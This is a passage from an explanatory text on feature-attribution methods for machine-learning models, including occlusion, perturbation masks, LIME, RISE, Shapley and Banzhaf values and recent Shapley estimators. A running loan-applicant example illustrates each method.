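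For an image, d is the number of positions of the square, which the analyst chooses. Fleuret, in *Visualizing the processing in the input*, notes that there would ideally be one for every pixel. With an image of 224 by 224 pixels and a square 32 pixels wide, moving the square one pixel at a time gives 37,249 positions, moving it eight pixels at a time gives 625, and laying the squares side by side gives 49. The length of the step, or stride, mostly trades computing time against the resolution of the map.

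The size of the square matters more, because it determines what the analyst is removing. A small square can hide an eye but not a whole face. A large square gives a smoother map, but a low point on it could be due to anything the square covered. Some analysts instead remove superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, so that the removed region follows the outlines in the picture. Others change what fills the square. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used random pixels instead of plain grey, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016).

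The analyst also has to decide which output to record. Probabilities close to 1 can differ only slightly from each other, so some methods use the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability. Suppose the full image gives 0.999, covering one patch lowers this to 0.99, and covering another lowers it to 0.9. The second drop is eleven times the first in probability, but only about twice the first in log-odds (4.7 compared with 2.3). The order of the patches stays the same, but a coloured map of the drops would look quite different.

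Using the class's logit, its raw score before the network turns all the scores into probabilities, can also change the ranking of patches. A class's probability falls when a rival class's logit rises, even if the evidence for the original class is intact. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, count a visual cue as evidence for the predicted class if removing it lowers that class's logit, whether or not the label changes. A weakness of the logit is that it can fall without changing any probability, which happens when removing a patch lowers every class's logit by the same amount.

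Recording only the final label is the crudest option. If we record only the lender's decision, all three of the loan applicant's features score zero, because the lender still approves her when we remove any one of them.

### Words, columns and likely fill-ins

The same method works for text and tables. For a sentence of 20 words, the analyst runs the model 21 times, once on the full sentence and once with each word deleted or replaced by a placeholder. Deleting a word can change the meaning of the words around it. Removing "not" from "not a good film" turns criticism into praise, so the score for "not" also includes the effect of the change in what "good" conveys.

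For a table, the analyst replaces one column's value at a time. With zeros as stand-ins, the loan applicant's scores are

- steady income (a): 0.9 − 0.9 = 0
- owning a home (b): 0.9 − 0.9 = 0
- no missed payments (c): 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2

A global version, known as feature ablation or leave-one-covariate-out, retrains the model without each column and measures how much accuracy drops over a whole dataset. With d columns, this requires training d + 1 models instead of running one model d + 1 times. CXPlain reduces the computation for new inputs by computing leave-one-out scores for a set of examples, then training a second model to predict such scores directly.

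Prediction difference analysis (PredDiff), which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2017, keeps the leave-one-out score but replaces the grey square with an average over likely fill-ins:

aᵢ = f(x) − E[f(X) given that all features except i keep their values]

The method estimates the missing pixels in an image patch from the pixels bordering it. It makes several estimates, runs the network on the image with each one filled in, and averages the outputs. With ten estimates at each of 625 positions, this takes 6,251 runs instead of 626.

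Of the twenty past applicants, eight have both a steady income and a home. Six of them have a clean payment record and score 0.9, and two have missed payments and score 0.7, so their average is 0.85. The applicant's payment record therefore scores 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 instead of 0.2, because most people who match her on the other two features also have a clean record. Income and home still score zero. For income, the seven people who own a home and have never missed a payment all score 0.9, whether or not they have a steady income.

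A better fill-in therefore doesn't repair the two zeros, which come from removing one feature at a time.

### Redundancy

Income and home both have occlusion scores of zero because each can stand in for the other, which is the overdetermination described earlier. Removing both lowers the applicant's output by 0.6, but neither feature's score includes any of that drop. Her three occlusion scores therefore add up to only 0.2, although her features together raise the output by 0.8.

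Photographs often contain redundant features, such as the wheels of a car or the two eyes of a face. If a network can recognise the car from any one wheel, hiding one wheel at a time with a square will leave the map blank over all of them. A score of zero therefore shows only that the model can do without the feature when everything else is present, not that it ignores the feature.

Besides undercounting features that can replace each other, occlusion double-counts features that only work together. Suppose a stricter lender requires both a steady income and a home, so the model uses min(a, b), the smaller of the two values, instead of max(a, b). Removing either one now loses the whole 0.6. The scores become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, which add up to 1.4 even though the total to be explained is still 0.8.

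Covert and colleagues analyze occlusion using cooperative game theory. Several methods score a feature by a weighted average of its contributions to every subset of the other features. Occlusion puts all the weight on the feature's contribution to the full set of other features. A feature with no effect on any subset therefore scores zero, but so can a feature that affects the prediction only when some of the others are also removed.

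A bigger patch sometimes helps. Suppose the three loan features lie in a row, like pixels in a strip, and the patch can cover one feature or two neighbouring ones.

| Order of the features | Patch covers | Drop in the score at each position |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | one | 0, 0, 0.2 |
| a, b, c | two | 0.6 (a and b), 0.2 (b and c) |
| a, c, b | one | 0, 0.2, 0 |
| a, c, b | two | 0.2 (a and c), 0.2 (c and b) |

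When a and b are neighbours, doubling the patch to cover two features moves the peak of the map from the payment record to income and home. But if c lies between them, no two-feature patch covers both, so the map never shows their joint effect. Similarly, in an image, a larger square will reveal the redundancy between two eyes but may well not reveal it between wheels at opposite ends of a car.

Comparing maps at two or three patch sizes takes little compute and can help detect redundancy. If a region matters only when the larger square covers it, it may contain redundant parts. Removing every pair of squares would be more reliable, but 625 positions form 195,000 pairs, and extending the test to triples would add about 40 million combinations.

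### Searching for a region

Instead of trying all the combinations, an analyst can search for a good one. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, set up two such searches, which they call games. The deletion game looks for a small region whose removal makes the output collapse. The preservation game looks for a small region that keeps the output high when everything else has gone. For a set of features S and a price λ for each feature in it, the two objectives are

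- deletion: minimise u(D without S) + λ|S|
- preservation: maximise u(S) − λ|S|

where |S| is the number of features in S. The price is necessary because otherwise the best way to lower the output would often be to delete the whole image. Here is the deletion game for the loan applicant with λ = 0.25:

| Deleted | Score from what is left | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
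| a alone, or b alone | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| **a and b** | **0.3** | **0.50** | **0.80** |
| a and c, or b and c | 0.7 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| all three | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The search deletes both income and home, the pair that occlusion missed. But the result depends heavily on λ, the penalty for deletion. The search deletes everything if λ is below 0.2 and nothing if λ is above 0.3.

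For preservation, we can look for the smallest set of kept features that scores at least 0.7. Income alone and home alone are equally good solutions, but a search that returns only one doesn't reveal the other. An applicant who is told that her steady income was enough will not learn that her home would also have been enough.

Neither search selects the payment record, the only feature to which occlusion gave a nonzero score.

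### Features whose loss matters and features that are enough

The parts that must be removed to lower a score can differ from the parts that are enough to maintain it, so deletion and preservation can give different answers. The original lender accepts a steady income or a home, so the score stays at 0.7 if either one is kept and drops only if both are removed. The stricter lender requires both, so removing either one lowers the score to 0.3, and both must be kept to hold it at 0.7.

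There is still a link between the two kinds of set. If a deletion brings the score below 0.7, it must remove at least one feature from every set that is enough for 0.7. Otherwise some such set would survive intact and hold the score up. (This assumes that keeping extra features never lowers the output, which is true of both lenders but not of every image classifier.)

*Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion masks for image classifiers are sparser than preservation masks, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it. Another possible explanation is that altering a few well-chosen pixels can change a network's prediction even when those pixels were never evidence for the class.

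It is easy to confuse a region the network needs with one that is enough for recognition when describing a result. Fong and Vedaldi use the deletion game for their pictures and find, among other things, the face of a Pekingese and the upper half of a truck. They call these regions "minimally sufficient parts", but the deletion game shows only that recognition fails without them. Testing whether a region is sufficient requires blurring everything else and running the network again.

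A region that is enough to preserve the prediction with one replacement for the rest of the image may not be enough with another. The condition for an anchor is stricter, because the prediction must stay the same across many different values of the other features.

### Soft masks and artefacts

An exact search has to examine every subset of features. A coarse grid of 28 by 28 cells has about 10²³⁶ subsets, so the image methods search approximately. They give each cell a number m between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the cell, 0 removes it, and a value in between partly fades or blurs it. The output then changes smoothly with m, so the analyst can use gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Each step computes how a small change in each cell's m would affect the objective, then adjusts all the cells at once.

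Because the cells change together, the search can find combinations that occlusion would miss. But it needs the network's gradients as well as its outputs, so it can't be used on most commercial systems. It also tests inputs that don't clearly correspond to removing anything. In the loan example, mask values of 0.5 on income and home would send the model (0.5, 0.5, 1), which describes an applicant with half a steady income and half a home.

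A worse problem is that the search can lower the probability by adding artefacts instead of deleting the object. Small, unnatural patterns can change a neural network's output, and a procedure that adjusts hundreds of cells to lower a probability is well suited to finding them. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask formed swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp marks to the sky and left in place the pole it should have deleted. They found that constant colours and noise cause more of these artefacts than blur because they create stronger contrasts.

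Their remedy is to make the mask too crude to hold such a pattern. They learn it on the 28 by 28 grid, enlarge it eight times and blur it. They shift it by a few random pixels during the search, so that a pattern which depends on exact alignment stops working. And they add a penalty on differences between neighbouring cells, which is called total variation. The full objective is

minimise λ₁ · (amount removed) + λ₂ · (total variation of m) + average over shifts of f(altered image)

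The search takes 300 steps.

For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the label's probability more than blurring the jar. The training pictures for that class apparently contained more spoons than jars. Fong and Vedaldi also simplified their masks to plain shapes and used them to apply blur, noise or a constant colour to 5,000 images. All three lowered the probabilities quickly, which suggests that most of the masks covered real evidence and did not just reflect a weakness to blur.

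Learned masks did better than occlusion on one test and worse on another. When Fong and Vedaldi used each map to draw a box around the object, the error rate was 44.0% for the masks and 51.2% for occlusion. In the pointing game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the named object, the masks scored 37.5% and occlusion scored 44.5%. The masks did badly on small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the penalties that keep out artefacts. Both tests measure only how well a map locates the object, so a map that highlighted the spoon would count as a miss even if the spoon was the true reason for the prediction.

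### Fixing the size of the mask

The deletion objective adds a probability, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare them. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, raise this objection to the 2017 method and fix the area instead. They look for the smooth mask that gives the highest output while keeping, say, 10% of the image. They repeat the search for several areas and report the smallest area whose output reaches a chosen threshold, usually the output for the whole image.

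To hold the mask's area fixed, the method sorts the mask's values from lowest to highest and compares them with a target list. For ten cells and an area of 20%, that list is eight zeros followed by two ones. A heavy penalty on the differences pushes the mask towards the right area and its values towards 0 and 1, which removes most of the half-faded cells. To make the mask smooth, each pixel takes the largest value among the nearby cells after discounting them by distance. An ordinary blur would average the ones with their neighbours and turn them back into fractions.

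Fong and colleagues can run their search to preserve the output, to destroy it, or to do both at once by maximising the difference between the region alone and the image without it. For the loan applicant, fixing the size at two features gives

| Set | Score with only this set kept | Score with this set deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| a and c | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
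| b and c | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The preservation objective selects the payment record and either income or home, while the deletion and combined objectives select income and home. The selection doesn't require a penalty λ, but it does depend on which of the three objectives the analyst chooses.

In one example, keeping about 15% of a picture of a porcupine gave a higher class score than the full picture, so the rest must have contained something that counted against "porcupine". Among the paper's masks, keeping more of the picture seems to lower the score only rarely. On 98.45% of the ImageNet validation images, the score never fell as the kept area grew towards the reported size.

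Fong and colleagues say that no smaller region would reach the threshold. This is true by definition for the exact solution, but gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given size. They also tested only six areas between 5% and 80%, so a reported size of 20% means the search succeeded at 20% and failed at 10%. The method is also slow, because each area takes 1,600 steps, or 9,600 per image, and every step runs the network forwards and backwards.

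FIDO-CA handles artefacts by changing what replaces the removed regions instead of changing the mask. It uses the preservation game, maximising u(S) − λ|S| over soft masks, and a generative model fills in whatever the mask removes. A plausible patch has no hard edges for the search to exploit. However, filling in likely values can make a different set look sufficient. For the loan applicant, the payment record alone scores 0.78 under conditional removal, which clears the threshold of 0.7, but it does not reach the threshold when zeros replace the other features.

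### Predicting the mask with a second network

According to *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018), optimising a mask takes hundreds of forward and backward passes per explanation. A second network can learn to produce the mask instead, as in the Masking Model that Dabkowski and Gal proposed in 2017. Training this network takes time, but each new explanation then needs only one pass. Because the network predicts the mask instead of optimising it for each image, the mask may be poor for an unusual image.

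Networks of this kind have generally marked pixels as important or unimportant without ranking the important ones. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train theirs to produce a ranking. At each training step they draw a random number k, keep the k features that the mask network ranks highest, and run the original model on them. They train the mask network to make this output as close as possible to the output on the full image. Because k varies, the ranking has to work for both small and large regions. They report that their method is fast and gives more faithful explanations on average than the methods they compared it with. They measure faithfulness by the quantity the network was trained to maximise, so this advantage is unsurprising, but they also report good results on other measures.

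Møller and colleagues show that one ranking can give the best set of every size only if the sets are nested, meaning each contains all the smaller ones. The loan applicant's best sets to keep can be nested: income, then income and payment record, then all three. Her best sets to delete cannot be, because the best single deletion is the payment record, which lowers the score to 0.7, but the best pair is income and home, which lowers it to 0.3. A ranking that puts the payment record first gets the pair wrong, and any other ranking gets the single deletion wrong.

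## LIME and SHAP: scoring features from many removals

Occlusion scores the loan applicant's income and home at zero because it never tests how income would affect the prediction for someone without a home. LIME and SHAP run the model on many subsets of the features, both small and nearly complete, and combine the results into one score per feature. An analyst can run all eight subsets of the loan features, but an image has too many to run them all, so both methods usually use a random sample, which introduces error.

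### How LIME works

A complicated model may behave quite simply near one particular input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, build LIME on this idea. They fit a linear model to the original model's behaviour around the input and use its coefficients as the explanation:

1. Choose features that a person can understand. For text, these are the distinct words of the document, even if the classifier itself works with numerical word vectors. For an image, they are superpixels.
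2. Draw altered inputs. Pick at random how many features to keep, then which ones.
3. Run the model on each altered input, with the other words deleted or the other superpixels greyed out.
4. Weight each altered input z by its closeness to the original x, using the kernel π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²). D is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls as inputs get further away.
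5. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K features and minimises the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the sample.

Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues first select K features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then refit those K coefficients by least squares.

Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, tested the text version of LIME on classifiers whose logic they already knew. This version draws 1,000 altered documents, and it removes every occurrence of any word it removes. One of their classifiers labels a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad", or if it contains "good". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "not" and "bad" the same positive weight, "good" a higher one, and the remaining words almost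 no weight. These are the right words, and the ranking is sensible because "good" is enough by itself. But a list of weights cannot represent the fact that "not" counts only together with "bad".

LIME can also reveal that an accurate model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. For one post, LIME's top words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

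The computing time depends almost entirely on the model. With 5,000 altered inputs, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016, while explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image network, took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits of LIME. First, the chosen features cannot capture some behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", greying out one superpixel leaves the rest of the picture sepia. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered inputs and showing users the result, which seems like the minimum to expect.

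### Shapley values

SHAP instead follows the game-theory rule for dividing a group's earnings. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and credit each feature with the change in u when it arrives. The Shapley value is a feature's average credit over all possible orders. With zeros as stand-ins, the loan applicant's three features have six orders:

| Order of arrival | Steady income (a) | Owning a home (b) | No missed payments (c) |
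|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| a, c, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| c, a, b | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Average** | **0.3** | **0.3** | **0.2** |

Whichever of income and home arrives first takes the whole 0.6, and averaging splits it evenly. Written as a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ],

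where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which the features in S, and no others, arrive before i.

The usual argument for this rule is that it is the only one with four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to u(D) − u(∅), the difference between the full input and the empty one.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal scores.
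- **Dummy.** A feature that never changes u scores zero.
- **Additivity.** If u is the sum of two set functions, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

For the loan applicant, we can get the feature scores from the axioms without listing orders. The model's score for her is 0.1 plus 0.6 · max(a, b) plus 0.2 · c, so additivity lets us treat the terms separately. The constant belongs to no feature. In the last term, a and b are dummies, so c gets all of the 0.2. In the middle term, c is a dummy and a and b are symmetric, so a and b each get half of the 0.6.

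In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee start from a slightly different list of axioms. One of them, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset as before. They show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy all of their axioms.

Lundberg and Lee also tested the scores against human judgement, using a story much like the loan example. Three men earn money according to the best quiz result among them. They get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they earn $5. The Shapley division is $3, $2 and $0, whereas occlusion would credit the first man with $1 and the others with nothing. The researchers asked 52 people to divide the credit, and 30 others to do the same for a made-up sickness score. The answers agreed much better with SHAP than with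 LIME or with DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. However, people asked to share out $5 will probably make the shares add up to $5, which favours a rule with the efficiency property. The experiment tested what people consider a fair division more than which scores help them understand a model.

All of these scores depend on the removal rule. If we use marginal removal over the twenty past applicants instead of replacing removed features with zeros, the loan applicant's Shapley values become 0.12, 0.12 and 0.10, which add up to the gap between her score of 0.9 and the average score of 0.56.

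### Banzhaf values

The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a 1964 measure of voting power, averages a feature's contributions over subsets instead of orders:

ψᵢ = (1 / 2^(d−1)) · Σ [ u(S ∪ {i}) − u(S) ],

again over all S without i. This is the same as the mean of u over subsets that contain the feature minus the mean over subsets that don't. For the loan applicant, it gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 once more. Income contributes 0.6 when home is absent and nothing when home is present, and home is absent in half of the subsets, just as it arrives after income in half of the orders.

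The two values differ for a model that outputs 1 if all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Income now changes the output only when it joins the other two. It comes last in two of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3, but {b, c} is only one of the four subsets it can join, so its Banzhaf value is 1/4. The three Banzhaf values add up to 3/4, although the features together raise the output by 1. With ten features, all necessary, each Shapley value is 0.1 and each Banzhaf value is about 0.002.

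Covert and colleagues point out that Banzhaf values, occlusion scores and the scores from adding features singly all satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity, so efficiency distinguishes the Shapley value from them. Banzhaf values instead have the property that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. In the model that needs all three features, merging income and home gives a two-feature model in which the merged feature has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, the sum of their separate values, 1/4 and 1/4. Its Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of income and home add up to 2/3.

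How features are grouped matters for images, where the features are superpixels and the software that draws them could easily have merged two patches. With Shapley values, such a merge can shift credit between regions. An analyst who needs scores that add up to the prediction should still prefer Shapley values, though Covert and colleagues say the choice may depend on the use.

### One regression behind several scores

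LIME fits a linear model and SHAP averages over orders, but the two are close relatives. Take the line b₀ + Σ bᵢ, where the sum runs over the features in S, and fit it to u(S) by minimising

Σ π(S) · ( b₀ + Σ bᵢ − u(S) )²

over all subsets S, with no limit on the number of features and no penalty. Covert and colleagues show that the choice of weights π(S) determines which familiar scores come out as the coefficients.

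| Subsets with weight | Resulting scores | Loan scores (a, b, c) | Intercept b₀ | Fitted value for the full input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full set and sets missing one feature | Occlusion | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Empty set and single features | Adding features singly | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| All subsets equally | Banzhaf values | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| All subsets, by the Shapley kernel | Shapley values | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

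The Shapley kernel is

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ],

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The denominator is zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite and the line has to pass exactly through both. That is how the regression enforces efficiency. With three features, the kernel weights the other six subsets equally, so the two exact points are the only difference from the Banzhaf fit. With 12 features, a subset that contains a single feature, or all but one, weighs 252 times as much as a subset of six.

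The equal-weight line predicts 1.05 where the true value is 0.9. It misses each of the eight values by exactly 0.15, and no other line has a smaller total squared error. The Shapley line is exact for the full input, the empty input and two others, but it misses the remaining four by 0.3, which makes its total squared error twice as large. Despite that larger error, the Shapley line is better for scores that account for this prediction, while the equal-weight line is better for predicting the model's output on partial inputs.

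### What LIME's kernel width does

LIME's own kernel gives the same regression different weights. Lundberg and Lee call it a heuristic choice and note that it does not produce Shapley values. To see what it produces in the loan example, we set the squared distance D² to the number of removed features and use each of the eight inputs once, with no limit on K.

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one, two, three features removed | Income and home, each | Payment record | Fitted value for the full input |
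|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02, 0.0003, 0.000006 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| very large | 1, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

A narrow kernel reproduces occlusion and a wide one reproduces the Banzhaf values. The ranking flips at a width of about 1.2, even though the model is the same. If the explanation is limited to one feature, that feature is the payment record below this width and income or home above it.

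A narrow kernel can make LIME miss a pair of features that can replace each other, even though it seems suited to local explanations. The kernel gives most of the weight to samples with few features removed, so when one of the pair is missing, the other is almost always present. The prediction then barely changes and both features get low scores, as they do in occlusion.

The way LIME draws its samples adds a second, less visible weighting. In the text version that Lopardo and Garreau describe, the number of deleted words is equally likely to be anything from one to the total. With 12 distinct words, there are 12 ways to delete one and 924 ways to delete six, so any particular single deletion is 77 times as likely as any particular deletion of six. Even with a very wide kernel, such samples do not in general produce Banzhaf values. Two people who report LIME scores may therefore have solved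 different regressions, so they should report the kernel width, distance measure and sampling scheme too.

### RISE: averaging over random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, wanted a score for every pixel without superpixels, whose outlines may not match the parts of the picture that the network uses. They multiply the image by many random masks, run the network on each result, and give each pixel the average output over the masks that keep it:

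aᵢ = E[ u(S) given that S contains i ]

Switching every pixel on or off independently would need an enormous number of masks, and the speckled images could distort the network's scores. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore draw each mask on a coarse grid, switch each cell on with a fixed probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to image size, and shift it by a random number of pixels. When a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training pictures contained few black sheep.

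If each loan feature is kept with probability one half, all subsets are equally likely. Four of them include income, and the model's outputs for those four are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, so income scores 0.8, their average. Home also scores 0.8. The payment record scores 0.75, the average of 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9.

These scores are much larger than the Banzhaf values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 because RISE doesn't subtract the average output when the feature is absent. A fourth feature that the model ignored would score 0.65, the average over all subsets. Subtracting 0.65 from the three scores leaves 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, half the Banzhaf values. So with this masking probability RISE ranks features as the Banzhaf value does, but a reader who takes zero to mean "no influence" will think that every pixel matters.

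RISE's estimate also has an avoidable source of noise. It adds up the outputs for the masks that keep a pixel, then divides by the expected number of those masks, not the actual number. A pixel that is kept more often by chance therefore gets a higher score. With 1,000 masks, this alone shifts a score of 0.8 by about 0.025 in a typical run, half the difference between the scores for income and the payment record. Dividing by the actual number removes this noise.

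### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates Shapley values by solving the regression on a sample of subsets. It computes u for each sampled subset, then fits the line with the Shapley weights, forcing it through the values for the full and empty inputs. Some software enforces this by giving those two inputs a very large weight, but that can make the arithmetic unstable, so it is safer to eliminate one coefficient by substitution.

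Evaluating u once often takes many model runs. With marginal removal over 100 rows, for example, evaluating 2,000 subsets takes 200,000 runs. The older way to estimate Shapley values draws random orders of the features and adds them one at a time. KernelSHAP gets more from each evaluation because it uses every subset to estimate every feature's score. Lundberg and Lee compared the two methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, repeating each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP needed fewer evaluations for the same accuracy, particularly when they added a penalty that favours few nonzero scores. The same test showed that LIME's scores can converge to values well away from the Shapley values.

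TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, without sampling. For a given removal rule, its running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. A tree's output is a sum over its leaves, so by additivity the algorithm can handle each leaf separately. Whether an input reaches a leaf depends only on the few features tested along the way, so the algorithm doesn't have to evaluate all 2^d subsets. One version follows both branches at a removed feature, as described earlier, and another uses marginal removal with a set of background rows. For a linear model with marginal removal, a feature's Shapley value is simply its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average.

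### Sampling error

The loan example shows how large the error from sampling random orders can be. In each order, the applicant's income contributes either 0.6 or nothing, with equal probability, so an average over n orders has a standard error of 0.3/√n. That is about 0.09 for 10 orders, 0.03 for 100 and 0.01 for 900. The payment record contributes 0.2 in every order. With 10 orders, either income or home scores below the payment record in about a third of runs, although both have a true value of 0.3.

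In all of those runs, the three scores add up to exactly 0.8, because any amount lost from income's score is added to home's. KernelSHAP's scores also always add up to the correct total, because the regression requires it. We therefore can't use a correct total to judge whether the sample was large enough.

LIME has the same problem, more visibly. Ribeiro and colleagues say that weighting samples by closeness makes their method "fairly robust to sampling noise", but this seems doubtful because weighting makes some samples count for very little. Suppose an image has 20 superpixels, LIME removes between 1 and 20 of them, D² is the number removed, and σ is 1. By the usual rule for weighted samples, 5,000 altered images carry about as much information as 540 equally weighted ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) concludes that LIME's explanations involve sources of uncertainty that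 users should not overlook. Limiting the number of features, K, makes this worse for features that are nearly tied. If the loan explanation may name only one feature and the kernel is wide, the choice between income and home depends on chance, and a second run may reverse it.

### Why pairing subsets helps

Evaluating each sampled subset together with its complement, the features it leaves out, improves the estimates with little extra computation. For random orders, the equivalent is to use each order and its reverse. Income comes before home in one of the two and after it in the other, so a single pair gives the loan applicant's exact scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

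Analysts used this trick for years without a general explanation of why it worked. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supply one. They split any set function into an even part, which has the same value for a subset and its complement, and an odd part, whose value changes sign:

u_odd(S) = [ u(S) − u(complement of S) ] / 2

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. If u is even and adding feature i to S raises u by some amount, then adding i to the set of all other features not in S lowers u by the same amount. The Shapley formula weights these two contributions equally, so they cancel. Evaluating subsets in pairs lets the regression fit the odd part without interference from the even part.

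Mayer and Wüthrich showed earlier that paired KernelSHAP recovers Shapley values exactly if features interact at most two at a time, as in the loan model. Some error remains with the model that needs all three features, but pairing each order with its reverse still halves the variance compared with the same number of independent orders. Pairing isn't guaranteed to help, because it also halves the number of independent subsets in the sample, but it helped on every dataset in Fumagalli and colleagues' tests.

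### Newer estimators

KernelSHAP's successors change which subsets they evaluate, the model they fit to the results, or both. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which chooses subsets by their statistical leverage, a measure of how much a single data point can influence a regression. The paper proves that the number of evaluations needed for a good estimate grows only slightly faster than the number of features. *PolySHAP* (2026) replaces KernelSHAP's linear model with a polynomial, which has terms for features acting together, and reports better accuracy than KernelSHAP and sampling random orders. RegressionMSR fits boosted decision trees to the sampled values, computes the trees' Shapley values, then corrects them for the trees' errors.

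Fumagalli and colleagues' method, OddSHAP, evaluates paired subsets, uses boosted trees to find the most important odd interactions, and fits a regression on only those interactions and the individual features. They compared 11 estimators, using about 100 evaluations of u per feature, on predictions whose true Shapley values they could compute. The table gives the mean squared error, in millionths, for six of the estimators.

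| | DistilBERT, text | Estate, table | ViT, images | Cancer, table | NHANES, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 14 | 15 | 16 | 30 | 79 |
| Evaluations | 1,440 | 1,722 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 |
| Random orders | 620 | 5,300 | 120 | 110 | 3,500 |
| Leverage SHAP | 77 | 340 | 35 | 32 | 620 |
| PolySHAP, third order | 80 | 0.32 | 38 | 40 | – |
| RegressionMSR | 31 | 13 | 10 | 300 | 240 |
| FFD-RD | 1,600 | 1.8 | 530 | 0.64 | – |
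| OddSHAP | 46 | 0.51 | 13 | 4.2 | 58 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank but was not the most accurate method in every case. FFD-RD, which uses a fixed design of subsets, assumes that interactions among five or more features are zero. It was the most accurate method on the cancer data, where the model consists of trees, but among the worst on the two neural networks, where such interactions apparently matter. PolySHAP's extra terms greatly improved its accuracy on the estate data but did not improve it on the other three datasets where it ran.

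OddSHAP needs at least ten evaluations per feature to run its regression. With fewer, it returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the sample is large.

All of these methods fix their sampling scheme in advance, whereas *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) chooses subsets as it goes. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for each unevaluated subset. It then evaluates the pair of complementary subsets that it expects to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier version, ShaplEIG, refitted the process at nearly every step and took up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations. ShapleyOG fits only the odd part and refits rarely, which made it between 233 and 1,634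 times faster with about the same accuracy.

In tests on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features, it had the lowest pooled error at every sample size from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP. Choosing the subsets takes under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, about a minute for 2,048, and about 15 minutes for 8,192 on the larger problems. The wait is worthwhile if one evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more. If one takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner. Simpler methods did better on a few problems with 20 or fewer features, especially with large samples, and Rundel and colleagues don't know why.
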